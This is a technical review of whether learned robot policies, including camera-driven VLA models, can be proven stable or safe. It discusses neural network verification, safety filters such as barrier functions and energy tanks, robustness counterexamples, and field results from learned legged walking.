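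These results also depend on simplified models. In the model with ten state variables, there are no disturbances and the drone's tilt changes at exactly the commanded rate, without lag. Ledesma Martin and Pauli model their machines in time steps of 0.05 seconds, using a standard approximation of the continuous equations. None of these proofs covers a range of masses or motor strengths, and researchers disagree about how much a proof about a model is worth for a real robot.

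Benchmarks from an annual competition also show the size of the networks being verified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place. The competition's benchmark for Lyapunov stability uses a network with 275 parameters and 6 inputs. Another benchmark, on neural certificates for control systems, has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and 2 to 6 inputs.

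The same competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so the number of weights is not the only obstacle. Verifying a classifier typically means checking whether small changes to one image can alter its label. A stability proof has to cover a whole region of states and bound the controller, the machine's equations and V together, and errors in one bound widen the next.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the network that runs can differ slightly from the one in the proof.

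### Why more state variables cost so much

If a verifier divides the range of each state variable into ten parts, two variables give 100 cells, six give a million and twelve give a trillion. A humanoid with 30 joints has 72 state variables, 60 for the joints and 12 for the position, orientation and motion of its body. Even halving each range gives about 5 × 10²¹ cells, which would take about 150,000 years to check at a billion cells per second.

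Good methods avoid most of this splitting. Harapanahalli and colleagues divided only two of their ten ranges, which gave 100 cells. But within each cell, they still had to check 2ⁿ combinations of extreme values for n state variables, which is 1,024 for the drone and again about 5 × 10²¹ for the humanoid. In continuous time, the verifier also has to bound the product of V's gradient and the machine's velocity. Straight-line bounds fit products poorly, and Li and colleagues name this as the main reason their method struggles in higher dimensions.

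Verification also has theoretical limits. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking simple properties of networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is NP-complete. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. The time can grow exponentially because each unit can be on or off, and a verifier may have to consider every combination. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each unit whose state is not fixed within a cell.

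Deciding whether a loop is stable can be harder still without a proposed V. In 2001 Vincent Blondel and colleagues studied systems that multiply the state by a matrix at each step and clip every number to the range from −1 to 1, which amounts to a simple recurrent neural network. They proved that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it is stable. A proposed V makes the problem easier because the verifier has to check only one step. But these are worst-case results, so an efficient proof may still exist for a particular robot whose structure an engineer can exploit.

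### Why camera input is a different problem

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, but faster verifiers would not be enough to certify a policy that uses such images. Because V depends on the state, the verifier has to compute the state one step later. The robot's next command depends on the next image, which depends on the lighting, the surfaces, the objects in view and any people moving among them. A model of the closed loop would have to describe all of this, but there is no agreed list of sufficient variables, and the list would change from one kitchen to the next.

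It is equally unclear what the robot should converge to. For the instruction "put the cup in the sink", many final positions of the cup and the arm are acceptable, and a different instruction changes the target. If the policy stores earlier images or is partway through a chunk of actions, the state also includes those images or the remaining actions.

One possible approach is to replace the camera with a network that generates images. A benchmark in the 2026 competition includes a generator that produces pictures of a vehicle ahead from its distance and a few numbers that control the surroundings. The benchmark connects this generator to a network that evaluates the images rather than a driving policy. The combined network has up to 68 million parameters but only 5 inputs, so a verifier can search over those 5 numbers instead of every pixel. If a driving policy replaced the evaluating network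 and equations for the vehicle's motion were added, a verifier could in principle examine the closed loop. The proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce, so glare or an unfamiliar vehicle on a real road could fall outside it.

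## Can a certified layer make an uncertified policy safe?

A policy that runs on camera images is far beyond current verifiers, but an engineer can put a small program called a safety filter between the policy and the motors, and prove properties of the filter instead. The filter passes on the policy's command unchanged if it is safe. Otherwise it sends a safe command, ideally the one closest to the policy's. The proof covers the filter and a model of the robot, so it holds for any policy, even one that sends random commands. It can show that the robot stays within a permitted set of states, as long as the sensors and motors behave as the proof assumes.

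### Three ways to decide what is safe

The balancing robot shows how the main kinds of filter differ. Suppose its motor can only deliver commands between −1 and 1, it must never lean beyond 1.5, and its policy has a weak gain of 0.5, which lets every lean grow by 50% a step. At a lean of 0.8, the policy proposes −0.4, which would bring the lean to 1.2. That is within the 1.5 limit, but no command the motor can deliver after that would prevent a fall.

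Reachability analysis finds such traps by working backwards from failure. Full effort can keep the next lean within 1.5 only if the present lean is at most 1.25. It can keep the next lean within 1.25 only from 1.125 or less. Repeating the step gives 1.0625 and eventually 1, the edge of the largest set in which the robot can stay forever. If an opponent also shoves the robot by up to 0.1 at each step, the limits are 1.2, 1.05, 0.975 and eventually 0.9. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, write the calculation without shoves as

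V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

where ℓ is the present margin to failure, here 1.5 − |x|, and V is the smallest margin along the best possible future. A state is safe if V is not negative.

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, and the filter limits how fast a command may use up what is left of it:

h(x(k+1)) ≥ ρ·h(x(k)), with ρ between 0 and 1

With h = 1 − |x| and ρ = 0.5, a lean of 0.8 gives h = 0.2, so h must be at least 0.1 after the step, which allows a lean of at most 0.9. The filter therefore changes the command from −0.4 to −0.7. The engineer has to know the right h beforehand. With h = 1.5 − |x|, the filter would let the robot reach a lean of 1.2, where no available command meets the condition.

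A predictive filter needs a backup policy and a small set of states that the engineer knows to be safe. It simulates the proposed command followed by the backup policy, and accepts the command if the simulated robot reaches that set. Here the backup could be the controller with a gain of 1.6. The proposed command of −0.4 would lead to a lean of 1.2, from which the backup cannot recover, so the filter rejects it and sends the backup's command of −1 instead.

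Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, compare these methods in a review of earlier work:

| Filter | What it computes | What it proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The largest safe set, before the robot runs | Some command always keeps the robot in the set, even against the worst disturbance in the model | Exponential growth with the number of state variables |
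| Control barrier function | The closest command that satisfies the condition on h, at every step | The robot never leaves the set where h is positive | Small at run time, but no general method finds h for a nonlinear machine |
| Predictive | A simulated escape after each proposed command | The backup can bring the robot to a safe set from every state it enters | Long simulations at run time, and frequent takeovers by the backup |

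Neural networks can approximate the first two for larger machines. Lunardi and colleagues mention one such method, which its developers tested with up to 16 state variables. But they warn that the guarantee holds only if the computed set is exactly invariant, which current approximation methods cannot generally ensure.

None of these filters makes the balancing robot stand upright. With the barrier filter, a lean of 0.1 grows to 0.51 before the filter intervenes. The filter then slows the growth, and the lean becomes 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97, approaching 1 without reaching it. In the model the robot never falls, but it ends up close to falling, with its motor near full effort. This h leaves no room for shoves, so a small one would tip the robot over. With the predictive filter, a robot that starts at a lean of 0.8 cycles through leans of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 forever. Both filters provide forward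 invariance, but not asymptotic stability.

### When the distance is half a second old

For a robot near a person, h can be a distance. Suppose a robot hand is 0.8 m from someone standing still, and it must stay at least 0.3 m away. Then h = distance − 0.3, and a barrier filter could cap the approach speed at 2h per second. The cap is 1.0 m/s at the start and 0.2 m/s at a distance of 0.4 m. Even if the policy always moves the hand forward at the highest speed allowed, h shrinks as 0.5·e^(−2t) and never reaches zero.

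Now suppose that the distance reading is half a second old, and that the hand was still at 0.8 m until the policy started to push. For the first half second, the filter continues to see 0.8 m and allows 1.0 m/s:

| Time | Distance with a current reading | Distance with a half-second-old reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
| 0.25 s | 0.60 m | 0.55 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.48 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.41 m | 0.11 m |
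| 1 s | 0.37 m | 0.05 m |

After one second, the delayed reading reaches 0.3 m, and the robot stops 0.05 m from the person. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the filter receives the current distance.

An engineer who knows the delay can allow for it. Capping the speed at 0.7h instead of 2h would keep the hand outside 0.3 m despite the old reading, though the hand would start at only 0.35 m/s. The filter could also subtract the distance the robot has moved since the reading. Neither correction accounts for a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, who would cross the whole 0.8 m in half a second.

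Acting in time steps is a much smaller problem than acting on old readings. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, derive a bound for a filter that applies the continuous-time rule once per step of length Δt:

h(k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ·h(0) − μ/(αΔt)

Here α is the rate in the speed cap (2 per second in the example), and μ is the largest error in one step from treating h as a straight line. When the robot approaches head-on, h is a straight line, so μ is zero. With a new reading every 0.01 seconds, the remaining margin shrinks by at most 2% per step. Around curved obstacles, the robot can cross the boundary by up to μ/(αΔt), which goes to zero as the steps get shorter.

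### VLPSA and its remaining collisions

*VLPSA* (Vision-Language-Poisson-Safe Actions; Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a barrier filter around π0.5, a successor to the VLA model π0. Depth sensors map the occupied space around the arm, and a computer solves Poisson's equation in the free space to obtain h. The solution resembles the temperature in a heated room whose obstacles stay at zero degrees, so h is zero on every surface and is positive and varies smoothly in the free space.

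The filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points on the arm and on any object it holds. It also enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points, so that no part of the arm between them can touch an obstacle. The policy's chunk of actions becomes a path, and a Lyapunov condition pulls the arm towards it. The filter may relax the Lyapunov condition but not the barrier condition. Solving the equation on a grid with 1 cm cells throughout the workspace would take about 260 milliseconds per update. VLPSA uses 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells near the task, which takes 8.5 milliseconds.

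Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter in 1,600 simulated episodes per method on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes without a filter and 91.2% with VLPSA.

SafeLIBERO came with an earlier filter, VLSA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. At the start of an episode, VLSA asks a vision-language model which object the robot is most likely to hit. It fits an ellipsoid around that object and keeps the robot's hand away from it. Wilkinson and colleagues reran VLSA under their own rules, and so did Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, who built a filter that guards the gripper, wrist and forearm:

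| Test | Filter | Episodes with a collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | None | 76.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| | VLSA | 27.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| | VLPSA | 8.8% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| Agarwal | None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| | VLSA | 30.8% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| | Agarwal's filter | 27.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% |

The two tests define collisions differently, but VLSA prevented most of them in both. VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as VLSA, though overall the two completed about the same share of tasks without one. VLSA did much better on this measure in the suite with varied goals (76.8% compared with 53.2%), and VLPSA did much better in the suite of long tasks (50.2% compared with 26.0%). Wilkinson and colleagues also removed one source of error for VLSA by supplying the correct obstacle instead of having the vision-language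 model identify it.

VLPSA's guarantee would rule out every collision if its assumptions held. The map has to contain every obstacle at its full size or larger. The joints have to follow the filtered speed commands closely enough, and a held object has to stay fixed in the gripper. The filter also needs a solution at every step, which may not exist if an obstacle approaches faster than the arm can move away.

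Wilkinson and colleagues give three explanations for the remaining 8.8%, about 140 episodes. Some obstacles never come into the cameras' view, even in a simulation without sensor noise. Some held objects slip. The third cause occurs only in the simulator, which calculates contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible objects. When the arm touches the invisible part of a shape, the contact disturbs the arm's speed, and it can then hit the visible object. They do not say how many collisions each cause accounts for.

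The 8.8% also depends on the definition of a collision. A collision counts only if the visible surfaces overlap, or if an obstacle moves although the simulator recorded no contact. Of the collisions the simulator recorded, 89% met this definition for the unfiltered policy but only 41% for VLPSA. If these shares carry over to episodes, counting every recorded collision would put VLPSA's avoidance rate at roughly 80%. The ranking of methods is still fairly secure, because the statistically clear differences between them remained under the benchmark's original criterion.

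For the hardware trials, Wilkinson and colleagues trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none of which included obstacles. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras updated the map, and the filter ran 150 times a second on a Franka arm. In a cluttered scene, the unfiltered policy hit several objects, while the filtered one completed the task without touching any. In another trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way while the arm completed the task twice, and h stayed positive throughout. These trials show that the whole system can keep up with a moving scene, but without trial counts they provide little evidence of how often it fails. Because the filter calculates h from the map, a positive h shows only that the arm avoided everything on the map.

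### Hazards that move after the filter has looked

The delay problem is extreme for a filter that locates an obstacle only once. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and tested a barrier filter in the style of VLSA, which received the obstacle's exact position at the start of each episode and no updates. Averaged over the four suites, the robot collided in 71% of episodes, compared with 76% without any filter. A filter that tracked the objects at every step reduced the collision rate to 27%. It uses the model's internal attention to identify which object the robot is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. The whole calculation takes 49 milliseconds per step, within the 50 available.

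Agarwal measured how much the filter's benefit depends on knowing the hazard's position accurately. When a hazard moved 25 mm from its recorded position, the filter kept 82% of its benefit, but at 50 mm it kept only 28%. In episodes where the hazard moved 300 mm, collisions occurred in 46.0% without a filter, 30.3% when the filter used the hazard's starting position throughout, and 22.4% when it tracked the hazard. Even when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion, the rate was 18.4%, so better cameras alone would not have prevented every collision.

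Agarwal lists other assumptions that the filter breaks. It predicts the motion of the arm's links only approximately, and it does not guard the elbow or upper arm. If it finds no safe command, it sends the policy's original one, whereas Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and not as a guarantee. (The collision criterion is also strict, since it counts any hazard that shifts by more than 1 mm. With the filter on, fewer than half of the flagged episodes in the moving-hazard tests included recorded contact with the robot.)

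A small physical robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the result is consistent with a true contact rate with the filter from 4% to 46%.

### A filter learned from images

Some failures are hard to write as a formula h. For example, a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets can spill them without colliding with anything. Nakamura and colleagues trained a network to predict how camera images change in response to the robot's actions. People labelled images as spilled or not spilled, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to estimate V, the smallest future margin, from the network's predictions.

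A classifier makes a poor margin because it gives nearly the same score to every image without a spill, then jumps when the sweets fall out. The filter therefore cannot distinguish a slightly risky action from a very safe one in time to prevent a spill. Adding a penalty during training made the score change gradually. V was also unreliable for the actions that the real policy would propose, because it came only from cautious practice runs. Mixing in runs of a task-oriented policy corrected this. When the policy proposes an action, the resulting filter, LatentCBF, compares up to 7,600 alternatives in about 10 milliseconds and picks the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition.

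They tested it on a real arm with a policy that they had deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Each method had 60 trials:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a cautious backup policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented spills by stopping the robot from lifting the bag, while LatentCBF often steered the robot to a better grasp. But Nakamura and colleagues state that the learned components rule out a formal guarantee. Sixty trials without a spill are consistent with a true spill rate of nearly 5%.

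*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) notes that most filters that work from images lack formal guarantees. It offers a probabilistic guarantee for a planner, not a filter for an existing policy. The planner uses conformal prediction, which sets a limit from the errors in held-out data, to bound the learned model's error at each step. It then plans motions that stay safe for every error within the bound. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps allows a failure probability of only 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 held-out transitions. With fewer, the bound is infinite. The guarantee also assumes that errors during operation resemble those in the held-out data, so it may not hold in a new kitchen.

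### Limiting the energy that a policy can use

Avoiding contact is no help to a robot that has to plug in a connector or wipe a table. For these tasks, engineers can limit energy instead of distance, by keeping the robot passive. In symbols, passivity requires

dE/dt ≤ F·v

where E is the energy stored in the robot's motion and its controller, F is the force of the surroundings on its hand and v is the hand's velocity. A passive robot that touches any passive object, such as a table or a spring, cannot produce an unlimited amount of energy. The engineer doesn't need a model of the object. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, also cite a converse result, that for every robot that is not passive, some passive object would make the contact unstable.

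An energy tank enforces this for any policy. In each step, it subtracts the motors' work from the remaining energy e:

e(k+1) = e(k) − w(k)·(q(k+1) − q(k))

Here w is the motor torque and q is the joint angle. The sum is exact for any step length if the torque is constant during each step and the sensor is at the motor. When the tank is empty, the filter cuts the policy's torque to zero.

The weakness is that the passivity proof holds however much energy the tank starts with. If the moving part of an arm has a mass of 5 kg, a tank of 10 joules lets it reach 2 m/s, and a tank of 1,000 joules lets it reach 20 m/s. Zanella and colleagues warn that overfilling the tank makes passivity a formality with no connection to safety. They suggest using reinforcement learning in simulation to estimate how much energy a task needs, and filling the tank with little more than that. An empty tank then also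 indicates that something has gone wrong.

A layer can also limit power. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) multiplies the policy's command by a factor between 0 and 1 to keep it within both the power limit and the remaining energy. If the limit is 20 watts and the command would use 50, the factor is 0.4. The formula uses the absolute value of the power, so it appears to weaken hard braking too.

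*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) applies these ideas to a VLA model based on OpenVLA. During contact, the model proposes how the arm should yield when pushed, as if the hand were a mass M on a spring of stiffness K with damping D, rather than moving the arm directly. Changing these values during contact can add energy. For example, if the spring is compressed by 2 cm, raising its stiffness from 500 to 2,000 newtons per metre adds 0.3 joules.

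A separate shield checks each proposal 250 times a second. It clips M, D and K to fixed ranges and requires enough damping to absorb any increase in M:

2D − (M(new) − M(old))/Δt ≥ 2d

where d is a safety margin. Adding 1 kg in a single step of 4 milliseconds therefore requires a damping of at least 127. An energy tank pays for the remaining increases in mass and stiffness, and if it is low, the shield makes only part of the change. Cao and colleagues prove that the stored energy, including the tank, then rises by no more than the surroundings supply plus a small numerical error per step, whatever the model proposes. The theorem assumes that the hand's speed and displacement stay within set limits.

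In 1,000 tests with hostile proposals, the system never violated the damping condition with the shield, but it did in 50.5% of tests without it. The lack of violations with the shield mainly confirms that the software matches the theorem. The results on a real arm are more informative. PaCo-VLA inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 of 30 for a controller with an energy tank and no VLA model, and the contact force never exceeded the warning level.

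Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passivity does not limit peak force, so they added a separate monitor that stops the arm at 25 newtons of sideways force. None of their 192 simulated connector trials with the shield violated passivity, but 4.7% exceeded a force or torque limit. In another simulated test, where random proposals replaced the model's, the robot completed none of its tasks, and 21% of trials went outside the safety limits even with the same shield active.

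### What a filter does not supply

VLPSA commands joint speeds and assumes that the arm follows them. If every movement towards the goal is unsafe, an arm on a fixed base can usually stop and wait. A walking humanoid may fall if it stops in mid-step, so its filter would need the set of states from which the robot can keep its balance. Reachability analysis could define that set, but no existing method can compute it for a humanoid with 72 state variables.

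Yang and colleagues avoid the calculation by using a barrier function for a simplified model of the robot, and only in training. In simulation, a filter based on this function corrects unsafe actions, and an extra reward encourages the policy to need fewer corrections. The policy then runs without the filter. A real Unitree G1 running such a policy avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. But without the filter, the barrier theorem no longer limits what the policy can command, and the robot's balance still comes from reinforcement learning.

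A filter also does not ensure that the policy finishes its task, and it can make finishing less likely. In the SafeLIBERO suite with varied target objects, VLPSA lowered π0.5's success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, though it nearly doubled the rate of success without a collision. The policy sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching. In Agarwal's static tests, 1.5% of episodes were collision-free but unfinished without a filter, compared with 21.9% with a filter that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm. The policy cannot respond to the filter's corrections until it produces its next chunk of actions, and the corrected motion may lead to states that were not in the policy's demonstrations.

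Finally, a filter protects only against hazards that someone has specified. In 6 of 624 episodes, Agarwal's vision-language model misidentified the hazard, and the filter guarded another object. VLPSA treats everything on its map as an obstacle, but the arm has to touch the banana and the bowl, so the software erases the boxes around them from the map. A person's fingers inside one of those boxes would presumably disappear from the map too. If the robot carries a cup of hot coffee, a filter that measures only distance will let it tip the cup over someone's lap, as long as the robot and cup don't touch the person.

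## Is a proof about a model worth having for a real robot?

Every proof about a policy or a safety filter applies to equations that describe the robot, and no real robot follows them exactly. Learned walking policies without any proof have also crossed mud, snow and mountain paths. Sceptics conclude that proofs are worth less than control engineers think.

### Errors in the model

A proof can be correct for the model and still not hold for the real robot. The balancing robot is provably stable with a gain of 1.6, but not if its commands arrive one step late. Contact is harder to model than delay, because engineers often lack good equations for it. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) say in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* that simulators can barely represent soft ground, slipping feet or crumbling terrain. An engineer therefore has no trustworthy model from which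 to prove that a robot is stable in mud.

Control engineers reply that they developed robust control for this purpose. It requires only a limit on how wrong the equations are. Suppose the balancing robot's motor delivers the commanded push plus an error. A steady error of 1 builds up a lean of 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67, and the controller responds with a command of 1.6 × 1.67 = 2.67. If the motor turns less than 1/2.67, or 37.5%, of each command into new error, the error shrinks on every trip around the loop. A steady error is the worst case here, so the same limit covers errors that oscillate, including those from a lag that nobody modelled. A full step's delay far exceeds the limit, because when commands reverse at every step, a late command differs from the intended one by 200%.

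Somebody still has to show that the real error stays below 37.5%. An engineer can do that for a motor by measuring its errors on a test bench, but it is harder to do for a foot that sinks into mud.

Engineers can also monitor whether explicit assumptions hold. At a lean of 0.5, the model predicts a lean of 0.2 one step later, so if shoves are at most 0.1, the next reading should be between 0.1 and 0.3. A reading of 0.4 means that an assumption has failed, and a supervising program can slow the robot down. But the warning comes after the failure, and it depends on the sensors. When VLPSA's cameras missed an obstacle, the filter had no reading that could reveal the mistake.

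Policies trained in simulation also depend on a model, the simulator. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies on a four-legged Unitree Go2, only one of which had learned to save energy. The policy that had not learned this reached harder terrain in simulation but failed all five attempts at a real course with two platforms and a downward ramp. The energy-saving policy succeeded in four of five.

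### Doyle's optimal controllers

The sceptics' best mathematical evidence comes from control theory itself. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) uses the gain that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. In continuous time, if the sensors measure every state variable exactly, the loop stays stable with any motor more than half as strong as the designer assumed, or with a lag of up to a sixth of a cycle. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) shows why engineers value this theorem. A rival flight controller had equally large margins in the case the study calculated, but the LQR margins hold at every flight condition in the design without a separate check.

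Most robots cannot measure every state variable, so engineers usually add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy readings and past commands. The controller and filter together, known as LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control, are also provably stable if the model is exact.

Suppose that the balancing robot's sensor is noisy and each reading arrives one step late. With equal weights and equal noise, the optimal design is approximately

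estimate(k+1) = 2·estimate(k) + u(k) + 1.6·(reading(k) − estimate(k)), with u(k) = −1.6·estimate(k)

The loop is stable if the motor strength b is 1, as the filter assumes. With exact, immediate readings, the loop is stable for any b between 0.625 and 1.875. With the filter, it is stable only for b between 0.86 and 1.33, because a wrong b corrupts the estimate as well as the motion.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked whether this tolerance has any guaranteed minimum. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." His example is an unstable machine with two state variables and a noisy sensor for only one of them. The penalty on deviations is q, and the assumed strength of the disturbances is σ. The optimal loop becomes unstable once the motor is stronger than assumed by a fraction

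1/(d·f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

With q and σ both equal to 1, that fraction is 5.6%. With both at 1,000, it is 0.09%, and it goes to zero as either grows. Each of these controllers has a valid stability proof. Doyle remarked that engineers had often raised these two settings to make a loop less sensitive to errors. In this example, raising them makes the loop more sensitive.

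Replacing the proof with trial and error does not avoid this fragility. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) searched for a high-reward policy on a version of Doyle's machine, from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy performed only about 8% worse than the optimum, but a motor 1.1% too strong would destabilise it, compared with 0.07% for the exact optimum. Adding random disturbances to the commands during training widened these margins but reduced performance somewhat.

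Doyle's result shows that a stability proof for one exact model guarantees little about similar machines. It doesn't refute proofs that cover a range of machines, and it helped to motivate them. H-infinity control, for example, limits the worst amplification at any frequency instead of minimising an average. The fragility comes from the controller's design rather than the machine. The technical note *doyle counterexample* reports that different noise weights restore nearly all of the LQR margins. In the same note, a simple controller that reacts to the error, its running total and its rate of change tolerates a motor at a third of its assumed strength.

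The problem still occurs in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) designed LQG controllers for the mirrors of the LIGO observatory. Every one that beat the hand-tuned controller on both performance measures tolerated lag poorly. The remedy was to add an H-infinity limit to the optimisation.

### The field record of learned walking

Lee and colleagues trained a policy that let the four-legged robot ANYmal walk through mud, snow and streams without cameras, although the training had included only rigid ground. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in underground search, the policy controlled two robots in four 60-minute missions without a failure. The team's older controller failed frequently in mud and thick vegetation. When the researchers added a 10 kg load, which the simulator had never included, the robot climbed steps of up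 to 13.4 cm with the learned policy and none with the older controller.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added vision in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. The ANYmal robot then completed a 2.2 km mountain hike with 120 metres of climbing in 78 minutes without falling, stopping only to have a loose shoe fixed and its batteries replaced. A hiking planner's estimate for a person is 76 minutes.

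Humanoids now have comparable results. In *SOLO* (2026), one walked a continuous 1.5 km outdoor route without help and climbed more than 100 stairs in one uninterrupted run. In *ReLoco* (2026), another walked outdoors for about ten minutes in total without falling. The researchers also kicked it 47 times while it stood. It stayed up five times, fell and got up again 34 times, and triggered its hardware protection the other eight times.

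Harder courses still cause failures. The humanoid in *RPL* (2026) completed a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones in six of ten runs. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports that its policy succeeded in all ten trials on stairs but in eight of ten over a deep gap, which it had crossed every time in simulation.

These results show that training can produce better walking than hand-designed models, and that a robot can walk well without a proof. They don't show that uncertified policies beat certified ones. Lee and colleagues call the older ANYmal controller model-based, which means its designers used equations of motion, not that anyone had proved it stable in mud. *SLR* (2024) reports that a learned policy also outperformed the Unitree Go2's built-in predictive controller, but it doesn't describe that controller as certified either.

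Success in the field shows much less about rare events. If failures are independent, four hours without one are consistent with a failure every 80 minutes on average, and 1.5 km without a fall is consistent with a fall every 500 metres. A policy that succeeds in the field can also fail in untested situations, even easy ones. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that walked indoors and outdoors but tended to fail while standing still on a slope, which its training didn't include.

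### Predictive control before its theory

Sceptics can also point to the history of predictive control. A predictive controller simulates its model several steps ahead, finds the best sequence of commands, executes the first one and repeats. Song and colleagues recall that refineries and chemical plants used this method successfully for years before anyone had a theory of its stability. Operators got stable behaviour by making the controller look far enough ahead.

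The balancing robot shows why that works. Suppose that the controller minimises x² + u², summed over the present step and any later steps it considers:

| Steps considered | Resulting gain | Lean after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Doubles |
| 2 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 3 | 1.5 | Halves |
| 4 | 1.6 | Falls to 40% |

An operator could discover by experiment that four steps are enough. Theory later explained such findings and revealed failures that experiments could miss. Song and colleagues cite a proof that some predictive controllers have zero robustness, meaning that an arbitrarily small disturbance can destabilise them. This can happen when the best command jumps as the state changes. If a robot is heading straight for a pole, steering left and steering right may be equally good, and tiny sensor errors could then make it switch between them until it hits the pole.

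The history supports the sceptics on one point, that useful practice can come before proof. It is a weaker precedent for humanoids, because many chemical processes change slowly and settle by themselves, while a standing robot's state changes quickly and does not settle without control.

### The cost of caution

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, so the robot must act as if it might happen next. For example, the robot hand whose distance readings were half a second old needed a lower speed cap to make up for the delay, and with that cap it takes about 1.45 seconds instead of 0.8 to close the distance from 0.8 m to 0.4 m. If the person might also walk towards the hand at 1.6 m/s, a reading of 1.1 m no longer ensures that 0.3 m remains. The hand would have to hold still or back away whenever the reading was below 1.1 m.

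Most certificates are also conservative. They rely on conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for stability, so some stable policies fail them. Song and colleagues identify unnecessary conservatism as a problem when researchers combine such certificates with reinforcement learning.

The usual reply is that a guarantee limits performance less when the robot has better knowledge. With fresh distance readings, for example, the hand could move faster under the same rule. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) makes this precise for LQG controllers built from an estimated model. If the model's error is below a limit that depends on the machine, the loop is stable and its performance falls short of optimal by an amount at most proportional to the square of the error. Halving the error therefore cuts that bound to a quarter. Stability constraints also don't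 always reduce performance, since Song and colleagues' constrained peg policy also earned the higher reward.

### Necessary, or useful evidence?

The claim that no robot should work near people without a guarantee is much stronger than the claim that a guarantee is useful evidence. Stein came close to the stronger claim for dangerous unstable machines when he demanded that engineers check the worst disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues write about preserving the closed-loop properties "required for reliable deployment". That requires the robot to have the properties, which it can do without anyone having proved them.

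Song and colleagues take a more limited position, warning against learning by trial and error without any stability analysis. Lee and colleagues argue from field tests that training in simple simulations can produce very robust walking, but that doesn't settle what evidence we need before a robot works beside a child.

The objections about model error and field success count mainly against the strong claim that a robot needs a proof of its whole policy to work near people. If it did, no camera-driven humanoid could work near people today unless barriers or enforced distances protected them. An incomplete proof can still rule out an oscillation that ten trials would miss.

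### Wrong goals and misread scenes

Neither stability nor boundedness depends on whether the robot has the right target. A robot that mistakes bleach for vinegar can still pour it smoothly and accurately. The Physical AI Safety Institute points out that classical robot safety deals almost entirely with narrow tasks and clearly defined hazards. The institute is more concerned about robots that follow a malicious instruction or pursue a goal that people do not share.

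Checking a robot's actions against its instruction leaves the opposite gap, because actions that match the instruction can still be physically unsafe. *STAGE* (2026) presents tools that compare a VLA model's actions with its instruction and flag when it reaches for the wrong object, but its ethics statement says they do not verify collision risk, contact dynamics or recovery. *Action Hallucination in Generative Visual-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes models that generalise well to new instructions but still produce impossible movements, such as a grasp that passes through an object. A robot near people needs safeguards against both misread instructions and physical errors.

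### Can anyone verify that a VLA model understands physics?

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that VLA models "cannot be verified to perform physical reasoning". They divide a policy's information into semantics, such as which object is the cup and what the instruction means, and physical context, such as mass, friction and the shape of a contact. The action a should depend on both:

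a ~ π(a | semantics, physical context)

In their view, much of the field assumes without evidence that semantics alone is nearly enough:

π(a | semantics, physical context) ≈ π(a | semantics)

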